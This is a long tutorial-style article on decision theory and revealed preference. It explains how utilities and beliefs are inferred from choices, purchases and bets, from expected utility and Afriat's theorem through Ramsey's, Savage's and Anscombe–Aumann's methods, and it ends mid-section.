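# Inferring an Agent's Utilities and Beliefs from Its Choices

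## What is inferred from an agent's choices, and how a fit works

An observer can often infer what an agent wants and believes from what it does. Someone who carries an umbrella under a clear sky probably expects rain, or hates getting wet, or some of both. Several fields have formalised this reasoning. Economists call it revealed preference analysis. In philosophy, Frank Ramsey used expected utility theory in 1926 to infer the strength of a person's beliefs from their behaviour, and Donald Davidson later gave the name "radical interpretation" to the wider project of inferring attitudes from actions (Thoma, *Decision Theory*). Computer scientists who infer a goal from recorded sequences of actions call their version inverse reinforcement learning.

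The procedure is much the same in all cases. The observer assumes a rule by which the agent decides, then searches for the wants and beliefs that would make the rule produce the observed choices. An agent is anything that chooses among options, whether a shopper or a computer program.

### Acts, states and outcomes

Decision theorists break a choice into acts, states and outcomes. An act is something the agent can do. A state is a condition of the world that affects the outcome but that the agent does not control. An outcome is what the agent ends up with, given the act and the state. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* uses the example of a long walk when it might rain. The acts are taking an umbrella and leaving it at home, the states are rain and no rain, and the outcomes are staying dry but having to carry the umbrella, getting wet, and staying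 dry with both hands free.

A utility function assigns numbers to outcomes so that an observer can describe the agent's choices as seeking higher values. A belief is the probability an agent assigns to a state of the world, or to what an action will lead to. Subjective expected utility is the rule that joins them: choose the act with the highest average utility, weighted by the agent's own probabilities. In symbols, the expected utility of an act A is

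EU(A) = Σ p(s) · u(A, s)

where the sum runs over the states s, p(s) is the agent's probability for s, and u(A, s) is the utility of the outcome that A brings about in s. (The formula assumes that the act does not change how likely the states are, which is safe enough for umbrellas and rain.)

Suppose the walker believes the probability of rain is 0.6 and assigns utility 10 to being dry and free, 5 to being dry and encumbered, and 0 to being wet. Taking the umbrella gives 5 for certain. Leaving it gives an expected utility of 0.6 × 0 + 0.4 × 10 = 4, so the walker takes it. If the utilities are instead 8, 4 and 2, the ranking of the outcomes is the same, but leaving the umbrella now gives 4.4 and taking it gives 4, so the walker leaves it. The choice depends on the sizes of the gaps between utilities, so an observer who knows only how the agent ranks the outcomes cannot yet predict what it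 will do.

### The von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms

Choices among risky options supply the sizes of the gaps. In the 1940s John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern worked out the conditions under which this is possible. Their objects of choice are lotteries, meaning options that yield each outcome with a given probability, and their theorem rests on four axioms about the agent's preferences:

- **Completeness.** Given any two lotteries, the agent prefers one of them or is indifferent.
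- **Transitivity.** If the agent likes A at least as much as B, and B at least as much as C, it likes A at least as much as C.
- **Continuity.** If A is better than B and B is better than C, some mixture of A and C is exactly as good as B. This excludes an outcome so bad that the agent would refuse any chance of it, however small.
- **Independence.** Mixing two lotteries with the same third one, in the same proportion, does not change which of them the agent prefers. Someone who would rather go to the beach than to the museum should also prefer a coin toss between the beach and staying home to a coin toss between the museum and staying home.

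An agent that meets all four conditions behaves as if it were maximizing the expectation of some utility function, and the proof shows how to find that function. The worst outcome is assigned a utility of 0 and the best a utility of 1. To find the utility of an outcome in between, we find the gamble between the best and worst outcomes that the agent considers exactly as good as having the middle outcome for sure. The chance of the best outcome in that gamble is the middle outcome's utility. With utilities of 10, 5 and 0, the walker is indifferent between being dry but encumbered and a gamble with a 1/2 chance of the best outcome. With 8, 4 and 2, the chance is 1/3. Leaving the umbrella at home is a gamble with a 0.4 chance of the best outcome, and the two sets of utilities led to opposite choices because 0.4 lies between 1/3 and 1/2.

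Setting the ends at 0 and 1 was arbitrary, because multiplying every utility by the same positive number, or adding the same number to all of them, doesn't change any choice. Preferences therefore determine utilities only up to the choice of scale and zero point, as with temperature in Celsius and Fahrenheit. An observer can say that the difference in utility between two outcomes is twice the difference between two others, but it is meaningless to say that one outcome has twice the utility of another, since that ratio depends on where zero is set.

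Von Neumann and Morgenstern took the probabilities in their lotteries as given. Leonard Savage later derived both probabilities and utilities from preferences, using stronger assumptions.

The axioms also rule out less behaviour than they seem to, unless the observer commits to a list of outcomes in advance. Thoma discusses an agent that prefers b to a, c to b, and a to c, which violates transitivity. If the observer relabels the two appearances of a as "a when the alternative is b" and "a when the alternative is c", the preferences no longer form a cycle. If the observer may always do this, no behaviour contradicts the theory. So the fit already depends on a restriction on what counts as a different outcome, and the observer has to defend that restriction like any other assumption.

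### One umbrella, two explanations

A simple umbrella problem shows how belief and utility become hard to separate in an agent's choices. The scale and zero point of utility are arbitrary, so let staying dry without an umbrella have utility 0 and carrying one have utility −1, whatever the weather. Getting wet has utility −L, and the agent believes it will rain with probability p. Leaving the umbrella behind then has an expected utility of −pL, so the agent carries it when pL exceeds 1.

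After seeing the agent carry the umbrella once, the observer knows only that pL is at least 1. Suppose the observer then charges for the umbrella's loan and finds that the most the agent will pay, counting the nuisance of carrying it, is 2, so pL = 2. This fits Ana, who gives rain a probability of 0.2 and would lose 10 by getting wet. It also fits Ben, who gives rain a probability of 0.8 and would lose only 2.5. On ordinary mornings, they make the same choice at every price.

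Then something changes:

| Situation | Most Ana would pay | Most Ben would pay |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary morning | 2 | 2 |
| A forecast of 30% rain, which both believe | 3 | 0.75 |
| A warmer coat that takes 2 off the cost of getting wet | 1.6 | 0.4 |
| A warmer coat that halves the cost of getting wet | 1 | 1 |

The forecast raises Ana's estimate of the chance of rain and lowers Ben's, so at a cost of 1 Ben now leaves the umbrella at home. The coat that reduces the damage by a fixed amount also distinguishes them, because that amount, 2, is most of what Ben had to lose. But the coat that halves the damage reduces both people's expected losses by the same proportion, so the observer learns nothing about the split between belief and utility. New conditions help separate the two only if they affect belief and utility differently.

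Econometricians call models observationally equivalent if they predict exactly the same observable choices, as the models of Ana and Ben do on ordinary mornings. A quantity is identified if the data and the stated assumptions fix it uniquely, and partially identified if they only narrow it to a set of values. In *The Identification Zoo*, Lewbel (2018) imagines that the observer knows everything that unlimited data of the given kind could show, and asks whether the quantity would then be known. In the umbrella example, the product pL is identified because it has the same value in all observationally equivalent structures, which is the criterion that Dufour and Hsiao (2006) state for any function of the unknowns. L is partially identified because p cannot exceed 1, so L must be at least 2. The choices rule out only zero as a value of p. Observing another thousand ordinary mornings would not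 narrow the possible values of L or p, and Lewbel accordingly treats identification as logically prior to estimation.

The same ambiguity affects laboratory work. In the ultimatum game, a proposer offers to divide a sum of money and a responder accepts or rejects the offer. If the responder rejects it, neither gets anything. Proposers often offer half, which experimental economists have taken as evidence of a preference for fairness. Manski (2004), in *Measuring Expectations*, constructed six hypothetical proposers by pairing two utility functions, one selfish and one fair-minded (giving equal weight to both players' payoffs), with three different beliefs about which offers a responder would accept. Two of the three selfish proposers offer exactly half because they expect that a lower offer would be too likely to fail. Two of the three fair-minded proposers also offer half, so an observer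 who began by thinking all six equally likely would learn nothing about fairness from seeing an even offer. The economist Caplin makes the same complaint about whole theories, many of which cannot be told apart using standard choice data.

### The parts of a fit

Unlike Ana and Ben, real agents make mistakes, so an observer needs more than a single equation to infer their utilities and beliefs from an inconsistent record of choices.

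The **data** must include more than the options chosen. *Choice and Market Design* (Alva and Doğan, 2021) describes an instance of choice as the chosen alternative, the set of alternatives it came from, and the environmental conditions at the time. In the umbrella example, these are what the agent did, what else it could have done, and the drawbacks of taking the umbrella that morning. An observer who does not know that the umbrella was broken will misread the decision to leave it.

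The **decision model** is the rule that turns utilities and beliefs into choices. In this example, the rule is "carry when pL exceeds the cost c". The model's unknowns are its parameters. Rationalizing the choices means finding utilities, and where needed beliefs, under which every observed choice was the best available. If the agent decides some other way, such as by copying the neighbours, the model is misspecified, but the fit will still produce parameter estimates.

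The **error model** assigns probabilities to departures from the rule. Without one, a single careless morning can contradict every possible value of pL. A common choice is the softmax rule, under which the probability of an option grows exponentially with its value. For the umbrella it gives

P(carry) = 1 / (1 + exp(−β(pL − c)))

where β sets how closely the agent sticks to the better option. At β = 0 it tosses a coin, and as β grows the mistakes die out. With β = 1 and pL = 2, the agent carries the umbrella with probability 0.73 when it costs 1, 0.5 when it costs 2, and 0.27 when it costs 3.

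The observer then **searches for the best parameters**, usually by maximum likelihood, which means finding the values that make the recorded choices most probable. Suppose the agent carried the umbrella at a cost of 1 and left it at a cost of 3. With β held at 1, pL = 2 gives this record a probability of 0.73 × 0.73, or 0.53, while pL = 3 gives it 0.44, so 2 fits better. With more data, the observer adds the logarithms of the probabilities, because a product of thousands of probabilities is too small for a computer to store accurately. Wilson and Collins (2019), in *Ten simple rules for the computational modeling of behavioral data*, warn that search algorithms can stop at a local peak, a point better than its neighbours but not the best overall. They advise restarting from many random points and keeping the best result. They also note that if a parameter has no influence on the likelihood,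 an optimizer will usually return a random value for it. This happens when an observer tries to fit p separately from pL. The software reports a rain probability to several decimal places, but the figure depends on where the search began.

One way to guard against this is to test the procedure on invented data. Wilson and Collins simulated players choosing 1,000 times between two slot machines that paid out on 20% and 80% of plays. Each simulated player kept an estimate of each machine's payoff, moved it a fixed fraction of the way towards every new result, and chose by the softmax rule. They repeated this 1,000 times with different known settings and fitted the model to the simulated choices. The fitted values agreed fairly well with the true ones when β was between 1 and 10, and less well outside that range. Once β is very large, raising it further hardly changes behaviour. Wilson and Collins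 call success in this test a best case, because the process behind a real person's choices is likely to be more complex than any model in the set.

The last part is the **test on choices not used in the fit**, which sets some choices aside and checks how well the model predicts them. A model with enough parameters can match any record; Wilson and Collins imagine one with a parameter for every choice, which fits perfectly and predicts nothing. The test exposes this sort of failure but not observational equivalence. If the reserved choices come from more ordinary mornings, Ana's parameters and Ben's will pass with identical scores, so testing the split requires mornings with a forecast or a new coat.

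### Predicting, explaining and judging

How much the split matters depends on what the observer wants the fit for. The observer needs only pL to predict choices on ordinary mornings, whether or not the agent calculates anything. Predicting choices under new conditions is harder because, as Manski points out, it may require knowing how the agent would form its beliefs there. For example, the forecast row in the table above assumed that Ana and Ben adopt the announced figure outright, but real people may discount it. In later work, Manski urges economists to measure how agents revise their expectations after unanticipated shocks.

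Explaining a choice means saying which beliefs and desires produced it. Thoma lists three conditions this requires beyond a representation theorem such as von Neumann and Morgenstern's. The agent's choices must mostly reflect its preferences, the preferences must mostly obey the axioms, and the resulting probabilities and utilities must correspond to the agent's actual beliefs and desires. The last condition is the most problematic because, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out, anyone who can be represented as maximizing expected utility with coherent probabilities can also be represented as having incoherent probabilities and failing to maximize expected utility. Some decision theorists, including Savage, accept this and treat the numbers as a convenient summary of preferences. Others think the numbers measure something psychologically real, and the Stanford Encyclopedia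 of Philosophy's *Notes to Decision Theory* gives an argument for this view from inference to the best explanation. That argument looks strong when the same p and L still fit the agent's choices after the forecast and the coat, but weak when the observer has seen only ordinary mornings.

To judge whether a choice is good for the agent, an observer also needs to know the actual probabilities. Suppose it rains on one ordinary morning in five and the umbrella costs 1. Ana is right to carry it, since it saves her 2 on average. It saves Ben only 0.5, so he would do better to leave it at home, though his record of choices is the same as hers. People do hold mistaken beliefs of about this size. Manski reports a 1994 survey of about a thousand Americans in the labour force, in which men put their chance of a burglary in the next year at 16% on average and women at 17%. A year later, 5% of the men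 and 3% of the women in a new sample had suffered one. An observer who assumed accurate beliefs would look at spending on burglar alarms and overestimate how much people dread burglary.

Even with corrected beliefs, an agent's utilities may not measure its own good, because utility in this sense measures what the agent prefers. People give money to charity, for example, and some would die for their children. The numbers also can't be compared between agents. Ana's 10 and Ben's 2.5 are multiples of how much each of them dislikes carrying an umbrella, so if there is only one umbrella, the fit gives no reason to hand it to Ana.

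## Recovering a utility function from purchases

The umbrella fit started with a formula and searched for its parameter values. With purchases, an observer needs to assume only that the buyer has a utility function of some form over bundles of goods and buys the best bundle it can afford. In 1938, Paul Samuelson proposed inferring preferences directly from purchases. If someone buys bundle x when bundle y would have cost the same or less, x is "revealed preferred" to y. If y would have cost strictly less, the preference is strict, because the buyer could have bought y and had money left for more goods.

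### Contradictions and cycles

The weak axiom of revealed preference forbids the simplest contradiction, in which x is revealed preferred to y on one occasion and y is strictly revealed preferred to x on another. It compares purchases only two at a time, so a longer contradiction can slip past it. Take a buyer who spends 8 on each of three shopping trips, with three goods on sale:

| Trip | Prices | Bought | Cost of A | Cost of B | Cost of C |
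|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (1, 4, 2) | A = (0, 1, 2) | 8 | 4 | 9 |
| 2 | (2, 1, 4) | B = (2, 0, 1) | 9 | 8 | 4 |
| 3 | (4, 2, 1) | C = (1, 2, 0) | 4 | 9 | 8 |

On each trip, the buyer passes over one of the other bundles, which costs half as much as the one chosen, and can't afford the third. No two trips conflict, but together they show A preferred to B, B to C and C to A. No utility function can fit these choices, because A's utility would have to be higher than itself. The generalized axiom of revealed preference rules out cycles of any length that contain at least one strict preference. With only two goods, the weak axiom is enough to rule them out, according to *Revealed preference and revealed preference cycles* (Dziewulski, Lanier and Quah, 2024), a survey of the field.

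### Afriat's theorem

Anyone who maximizes a utility function in which more is better will satisfy the generalized axiom. Sydney Afriat proved the converse in 1967. Suppose the observer has a finite record of prices p_i and purchased bundles x_i, and write p·x for the cost of x at prices p. If the record satisfies the generalized axiom, there are numbers U_i and positive numbers λ_i such that, for every pair of purchases i and j,

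U_j ≤ U_i + λ_i p_i·(x_j − x_i)

and some continuous, strictly increasing, concave utility function rationalizes the whole record. (Concave means that the graph never bends upwards, so further units of a good never add more than earlier ones did.) The requirement that more is better is essential, since a buyer who is indifferent between all bundles could have bought anything.

U_i is the utility of the bundle bought on occasion i, and λ_i is roughly the utility of one more unit of money on that occasion. A concave function lies below its tangents, and the tangent at a best affordable bundle has slopes proportional to the prices. So the utility of any other bundle is at most U_i plus λ_i times how much more that bundle would have cost on occasion i.

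A solution to the inequalities gives a utility function directly:

U(x) = min over i of { U_i + λ_i p_i·(x − x_i) }

If the agent could have afforded a bundle y on occasion i, its extra cost is zero or negative, so the i-th term is at most U_i, and therefore U(y) is too. The inequalities guarantee that U(x_i) equals U_i, so no affordable bundle has higher utility than the one the agent bought. Computers can find the numbers quickly with linear programming.

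For example, suppose that at prices (1, 2) an agent buys (4, 1), and at prices (2, 1) it buys (1, 4). Both purchases cost 6. Each bundle would have cost 9 at the other prices, so the agent never turned down one for the other and the record is consistent. The inequalities become

U_2 ≤ U_1 + 3λ_1 and U_1 ≤ U_2 + 3λ_2.

Setting U_1 = U_2 = 6 and both λs to 1 satisfies both inequalities and gives U = min(x1 + 2·x2, 2·x1 + x2). If the agent had instead spent 9 each time and bought the bundles the other way round, each 3 in the inequalities would have been −3. Adding the two inequalities would then give 0 ≤ −3(λ_1 + λ_2), which is impossible for positive λs.

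If a strictly increasing utility function can rationalize a record of purchases, a concave one can too, so Afriat's concavity adds no restriction. The assumption that goods are divisible does matter. Dziewulski and colleagues describe a buyer who takes one unit of good 1 at prices (3, 2) and one unit of good 2 at prices (2, 3), paying 3 each time for the more expensive good. These choices violate the generalized axiom. But if the goods come only in whole units and there is nothing else to buy, the buyer may like the two goods equally and have no use for the change. The axiom applies again if the buyer can spend the change on some divisible good, even when the observer never sees those purchases.

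### What the purchases leave open

The solution with U_1 = U_2 makes the agent indifferent between (4, 1) and (1, 4), but the two purchases don't require this. With U_1 = 8, U_2 = 6 and both λs still 1, the inequalities hold and the utility function is min(x1 + 2·x2 + 2, 2·x1 + x2). This function rationalizes the same purchases but ranks the first bundle above the second. Swapping the 8 and the 6 reverses the ranking. Utility is therefore only partially identified, in the sense of the previous section.

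Varian (1982), in *The Nonparametric Approach to Demand Analysis*, showed how to recover preferences and forecast demand without assuming any formula for utility, by finding conclusions that hold under every utility function consistent with the record. In the example, (2, 2) costs 6 at both sets of prices, so it can't be better than either purchase. A bundle with more of both goods than (4, 1) must be better than (4, 1). These two kinds of comparison bound the indifference curve through (4, 1), the set of bundles exactly as good as it, and the true curve can lie anywhere between the bounds. The bundle (3, 3) contains more of each good than an even mixture of the two purchases, so with a concave utility function it must be better than the worse of them, but the record doesn't show which purchase is worse.

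Forecasts are also ranges. Suppose both prices change to 1 and the agent has 5 to spend. Both earlier bundles now cost exactly 5, so whatever the agent buys will be revealed preferred to both. If it bought less than one unit of good 2, however, the new bundle would have cost less than 6 on the first occasion, when the agent chose (4, 1) instead, and the revealed preferences would form a cycle. The same holds for good 1 and the second occasion. A consistent agent therefore buys between 1 and 4 units of each good, whereas the budget alone would allow 0 to 5. If it buys (4, 1) again, the observer learns that (4, 1) is at least as good as (1, 4).

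More purchases tighten the bounds only on the agent's ranking of its options. Replacing U with its cube would preserve that ranking and leave every purchase the same, so purchases with certain outcomes do not reveal how large the differences in utility are. The walker's choice depended on the size of those differences.

### How easy the test is to pass

Passing a consistency test is weak evidence of utility maximization if almost any behaviour would have passed. Andreoni, Gillen and Harbaugh (2013), in *The Power of Revealed Preference Tests*, point out that when budget lines never cross, no choices can violate the generalized axiom. A consumer on the higher line can afford every bundle on the lower one, but not the reverse, so choices can only reveal a preference for bundles on the higher line over those on the lower. Household spending records come close to this case because incomes grow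 from year to year while relative prices stay fairly steady.

The power of a test is its chance of catching an agent that doesn't maximize utility. To measure it, the observer needs some idea of how such an agent would choose. In 1962, Gary Becker imagined consumers who pick at random from their budget line. Bronars (1987), in *The Power of Nonparametric Tests of Preference Maximization*, turned this into the standard measure, the share of such random choosers who violate the axiom. In the two-purchase example, the budget lines cross at (2, 2). A violation requires the agent to pick a point with less than 2 units of good 1 on the first line and a point with less than 2 units of good 2 on the second. Each has a probability of 1/3, so the test catches a random chooser one time in nine. The agent's lack of violations is therefore very weak evidence that it maximizes utility.

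Real experiments use more budgets. Andreoni and colleagues calculated that random choosers would violate the axiom 75% of the time in an experiment on generosity, where 9% of subjects did, and 91% of the time in one on gambles, where 44% did. They also criticise the random chooser as a benchmark because it ignores which points on the budget lines people choose. If the lines cross far from those points, the test can miss real departures from utility maximization even though it would detect random ones. Their alternative measure pools the subjects' choices on each budget and assigns them at random to imaginary subjects. For one pair of crossing budgets, Bronars's measure is about 12%, but the reassigned choices violate the axiom either 25% of the time or never, depending on what the real subjects chose.

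Cherchye, Demuynck and colleagues (2021), in *Are consumers rational?*, make random behaviour the default hypothesis, rather than utility maximization, and conclude that a consumer approximately maximizes utility only if the data reject that default. Gauthier, Malhotra and Troccoli Moretti (2026), in *A Frequentist Approach to Revealed Preference Analysis*, study how many observations are needed to detect a departure from rationality of a given size. They assume that a small change in prices can change purchases only by a limited amount. Any demand function that matches enough randomly sampled purchases must then be close to the true one everywhere, so an agent far from rationality will eventually fail a rationality test. The number of observations needed depends on how sharply demand can respond to prices, which an observer seldom knows, and the paper presents its bounds more as theoretical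 foundations than as a procedure ready for use.

### When the goods are payments in different states

Expected utility makes stronger predictions, and purchases can test those too. Let good 1 now pay one dollar if tomorrow is dry and good 2 one dollar if it rains. A bundle is then a bet, and an agent that maximizes subjective expected utility chooses it to maximize μ_1·u(x1) + μ_2·u(x2), where μ_1 and μ_2 are its probabilities for the two states and u is its utility for money. At the best bundle (if it includes some of both goods), the last dollar spent on either good must add the same expected utility. Otherwise the agent would do better to move a dollar across. So

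μ_1·u′(x1) / (μ_2·u′(x2)) = p1 / p2

where u′ is marginal utility, the rate at which utility rises with money.

The two purchases from the example pass the test. With even odds and u equal to the square root of money, the agent buys (4, 1) at prices (1, 2) and (1, 4) at prices (2, 1).

Suppose an agent buys (1, 3) at prices (1, 2) and (6, 4) at prices (2, 1). The second bundle would have cost 14 on the first occasion, when the agent spent only 7, so the purchases satisfy the generalized axiom. But on the first occasion the agent bought more of the rain payment although it cost twice as much. If u is concave, this makes sense only if the agent thinks rain is at least twice as likely as dry weather. On the second occasion it bought more of the dry payment at twice the price, which makes sense only if it thinks dry weather is at least twice as likely as rain, so no single belief fits both purchases.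 *Approximate Expected Utility Rationalization* (Echenique, Imai and Saito, 2021) explains why the older tests miss such a violation. Expected utility restricts the slopes of the budget lines at which an agent makes its choices, and changing how much the agent had to spend doesn't change those slopes.

Echenique and Saito (2015), in *Savage in the Market*, found the exact condition for a record with any number of states and purchases to be consistent with subjective expected utility and a concave u. The observer lists pairs of payments from the record, with the larger payment first in each pair. Across the list, each state must supply the first payment as often as the second, and so must each purchase. For each pair, the observer divides the price of the larger payment by the price of the smaller. The record is consistent if and only if the product of these ratios is at most 1 for every such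 list.

For the agent above, one list pairs 6 with 4 from the second purchase and 3 with 1 from the first. The price ratios are 2/1 and 2/1, and their product is 4. To see why this rules out expected utility, replace each price ratio with the ratio of marginal utilities that it should equal:

[μ_1·u′(6) / (μ_2·u′(4))] × [μ_2·u′(3) / (μ_1·u′(1))] = [u′(6)/u′(4)] × [u′(3)/u′(1)]

The unknown probabilities cancel because each state appears once on each side. In lists that compare payments across purchases, the unknown values of money on each occasion (Afriat's λs) cancel for the same reason. This leaves a product of fractions, each of which is the marginal utility at a larger payment divided by the marginal utility at a smaller one. If u is concave, marginal utility never rises with money, so each fraction is at most 1 and the product cannot exceed 1.

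It is harder to prove the other direction, that every record passing the test can be explained by some belief and utility function, because the unknowns multiply one another. Echenique and Saito convert the problem into a linear one and give an efficient algorithm for running the test. *Revealed Rationality* (2026) describes the result as doing for Savage's theory what Afriat did for utility in general, since Savage's axioms concern preferences over all possible acts, which no finite record contains. *New developments in revealed preference theory* (2019) interprets the condition as a form of downward-sloping demand, in which agents buy less of what costs more after accounting for their beliefs.

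The extra restrictions also make the test somewhat more powerful. On the example's two budgets, a random chooser fails it one time in six instead of one in nine. Real people often fail it. In *Decision Making under Uncertainty*, Echenique, Imai and Saito (2019) found that most of their subjects' choices fitted some utility function but not subjective expected utility.

If the observer knows the probabilities and assumes that the agent uses them, the test is stricter. Kubler, Selden and Wei (2014), in *Asset Demand Based Tests of Expected Utility Maximization*, divide each price by the probability of its state and apply a similar product test around every cycle of purchases. There are no unknown probabilities to cancel, so the states no longer need to balance and the observer can check more lists. The square-root agent passes if the true odds are even. It fails if the chance of dry weather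 is 0.8. At prices (2, 1), the adjusted prices are then 2.5 for the dry payment and 5 for the rain payment, but the agent bought more of the rain payment even though its adjusted price was higher.

Concavity is a real restriction here, unlike in Afriat's theorem. It means the agent is averse to risk, and an agent that likes risk could fail either product test while maximizing expected utility perfectly. This may not matter much in practice, because risk lovers tend to put all their money on one state, and about 76% of the subjects in the three large experiments that Echenique, Imai and Saito analysed in 2021 never did so.

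Fixed beliefs cause a different difficulty. Kubler and colleagues construct an agent whose utility for money depends on the probabilities. While the probabilities stay the same, the agent buys what an ordinary expected utility maximizer would, so an observer can tell the two apart only when the probabilities change. But in financial markets, prices and probabilities often change together, so the observer must also know what the probabilities are each time.

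Another possible explanation for the purchases of (1, 3) and (6, 4) is state-dependent utility, meaning that an outcome is worth more in one state than in another. For example, the agent's roof may leak, so that it badly needs about 3.5 dollars for repairs if it rains and has little use for more. Echenique and Saito show that the test for state-dependent utility uses only pairs of payments in the same state. This agent passes because its second purchase paid more than its first in both states. But if utility can vary with the state, purchases may no longer reveal the agent's beliefs. When u is smooth and the same in both states, the purchases of (4, 1) and (1, 4) imply that the agent thinks rain and dry weather are equally likely. When utility can vary with the weather, an agent that thinks dry weather is four times as likely as rain, but values money a quarter as much in dry weather, would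 buy the same bundles.

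## Recovering utilities and probabilities from bets

An observer who offers bets can choose their terms, instead of relying on market prices as an observer of purchases must, and can design each bet to measure one unknown at a time. But as Ana and Ben's case showed, a choice between bets depends on both beliefs and utilities, so the observer seems to need to know one before measuring the other. Frank Ramsey's 1926 essay "Truth and Probability" gets around this by starting with a single proposition (a statement that is either true or false) whose probability the observer can infer from the agent's choices before measuring any utilities.

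### Ramsey's procedure

Ramsey only sketched his method. *Ramsey Without Ethical Neutrality* (Elliott 2017) reconstructs it step by step. Suppose an agent prefers £100 to nothing, and set u(£0) = 0 and u(£100) = 1. The observer offers the agent two gambles on a coin. One pays £100 on heads and nothing on tails, and the other does the reverse. If the agent's probability of heads is p, the gambles are worth p and 1 − p to it. An agent indifferent between them must therefore have p = 1/2, however much it wants the money.

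The coin then serves as a measuring instrument for utility. Suppose the agent finds £40 for certain exactly as good as £100 on heads and nothing on tails. Then u(£40) = 0.5. If it finds £15 as good as an even chance of £40 or nothing, u(£15) = 0.25, and if it finds £68 as good as an even chance of £40 or £100, u(£68) = 0.75. The observer can go on halving the gaps as finely as the agent's patience allows. The coin also compares gaps that lie far apart. An agent with these utilities is indifferent between "£68 on heads, £0 on tails" and "£40 on heads, £15 on tails", which means that

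0.5·u(£68) + 0.5·u(£0) = 0.5·u(£40) + 0.5·u(£15).

The halves cancel, leaving u(£68) − u(£40) = u(£15) − u(£0). Belief has dropped out, and the observer has a statement about utilities alone.

With the utilities in hand, the observer can measure any other belief. If the agent is indifferent between £40 and "£100 if it rains, nothing otherwise", its probability of rain is 0.5. In general,

p = (u(sure amount) − u(losing)) / (u(winning) − u(losing)).

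If the agent had been indifferent at £15, its probability of rain would have been 0.25. An observer who skipped the coin and inferred the belief directly from the money amounts, £40 for a £100 ticket, would have reported 0.4 and mistaken the agent's declining interest in extra pounds for doubt about the rain. The procedure also predicts that if the probability of rain is 0.5, a bet that pays only £40 if it rains should be worth £15 to this agent. If the agent values it at £10 instead, its belief seems to change with the stakes, which Ramsey had to assume doesn't happen.

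The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Frank Ramsey* points out that Ramsey's definition also presupposes that an agent's degrees of belief in a proposition and its negation add up to 1. An agent with a confidence of 0.3 in heads and 0.3 in tails would also be indifferent between the two coin gambles, so the observer would record its confidence in heads as 0.5.

### Propositions the agent doesn't care about

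The coin has to be something the agent has no interest in apart from the bet. Suppose the observer uses a football match instead, and the agent supports one of the teams. If a win would please the agent by the same amount whatever it is paid, the measurement is still correct, because the pleasure adds equally to both gambles. But suppose £100 is worth twice as much after a win, because there will be a party to spend it on. The gambles are then worth 2p and 1 − p, where p is the agent's probability of a win, and the agent is indifferent when p = 1/3. The observer would record p as 1/2, and this error would affect every later measurement.

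Ramsey therefore required an "ethically neutral" proposition, one whose truth makes no difference to how much the agent values any outcome. Rain needn't be neutral in the last step of the procedure if the observer uses the utilities of "£100 and rain" and "nothing and no rain", rather than the same utilities for money in either weather, as in the simple calculation above.

The philosopher Jordan Howard Sobel argued that almost no proposition is neutral. Hardly anyone cares whether the number of hairs on Dan Quayle's head is even, but there are possible situations in which they have bet money on it. Elliott replies that Ramsey was comparing situations that differ only in whether the proposition is true, so any winnings would have to be the same in both. But this reply assumes that the world is built from independent basic facts, each of which could change while the rest stayed the same, and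 few philosophers now believe that. Elliott instead proves several new theorems in Ramsey's style that don't require neutral propositions.

Some of Ramsey's followers define neutrality by the coin test itself, so a proposition counts as neutral if the agent is indifferent to swapping the prizes. The football supporter passes that test at p = 1/3, so Baccelli (2019) objects in *The Problem of State-Dependent Utility* that this version assumes the problem away.

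The offers are also hard to make. Ramsey imagined an observer who had convinced the agent that he had "the power of the Almighty" and could therefore offer whole courses of the world as prizes. Richard Jeffrey noted that anyone who came to believe this would have changed their opinions about much else. Ramsey had himself rejected an earlier betting method because offering the bet might alter the belief. Richard Bradley suggests asking the agent to choose as if the options were available. This makes the procedure usable, but the data are then answers to hypothetical questions.

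### Savage's theorem

Leonard Savage's 1954 theorem starts from the agent's preferences among all possible acts, where an act is any assignment of outcomes to states, and doesn't need a neutral coin. If those preferences satisfy Savage's axioms, we can describe the agent as maximizing subjective expected utility. If we also require each outcome to have the same utility in every state, the preferences determine the probabilities uniquely and the utilities up to scale and zero point.

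Savage's proof derives the agent's beliefs before its utilities, whereas Ramsey derived utilities first. An agent that would rather have £100 if it rains than £100 if it snows evidently thinks rain is more likely. To turn such comparisons into numbers, Savage assumes that the states can be divided as finely as the observer likes. For example, a draw might have 1,000 tickets that the agent considers equally likely to win. If the agent prefers betting on rain to holding 499 tickets for the same prize, but prefers holding 501 tickets to betting on rain, its probability of rain lies between 0.499 and 0.501. A draw with more tickets narrows the range further. Once the observer has the probabilities, they can derive the utilities much as von Neumann and Morgenstern did.

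Several of the axioms, such as completeness and transitivity, are familiar. Under the sure-thing principle, Savage's counterpart to independence, states in which two acts have the same outcome don't affect the choice between them. Two bets that both pay £10 if it snows differ only in what they pay if it doesn't, so the agent should compare them on that alone. This principle allows the value of an act to be a sum of separate contributions, one from each state.

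But a sum of contributions doesn't yet contain any beliefs. To derive them, Savage has to assume that the agent's tastes don't vary with the state, which he does with two axioms, P3 and P4. P3 requires the agent to rank outcomes the same way in every state. Someone who would take an umbrella over a £5 note if it rains, and the note over the umbrella if it doesn't, violates P3, so the observer would have to describe the outcome as "staying dry" rather than "having an umbrella". P4 requires that the agent's preference between betting on two events not depend on the prize. If it prefers £100 on rain to £100 on snow, it must also prefer £10 on rain to £10 on snow. Otherwise the observer couldn't tell from the bets which event the agent thinks more likely.

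Baccelli stresses that even together, these axioms exclude only some kinds of state-dependent utility. If rain made every gain and loss matter twice as much, the agent would still satisfy both.

### Anscombe and Aumann's shortcut

In 1963, Francis Anscombe and Robert Aumann obtained a similar theorem much more simply by giving the observer a roulette wheel. Savage had started without any probabilities, but Anscombe and Aumann assumed that the agent accepts the wheel's stated odds. They also let an act deliver a roulette ticket in each state instead of a definite outcome. The observer can then find the agent's probability of rain directly, by finding the ticket that the agent considers exactly as good as "£100 if it rains". If that ticket gives a 60% chance of £100, the agent's probability of rain is 0.6.

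They apply von Neumann and Morgenstern's four axioms to these richer acts and add two conditions. The agent must not be indifferent to everything, and it must rank tickets the same way in every state, except states that never affect its choices, which get probability 0. The theorem gives unique probabilities and a utility function unique up to scale and zero point, again assuming that utility is the same in every state.

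The division of labour among the axioms is easier to see here than in Savage. The first four yield a separate list of utilities for each state. For an agent choosing among money prizes, the lists might look like this:

| State | £0 | £40 | £100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rain | 0 | 0.3 | 0.6 |
| Dry | 0 | 0.2 | 0.4 |

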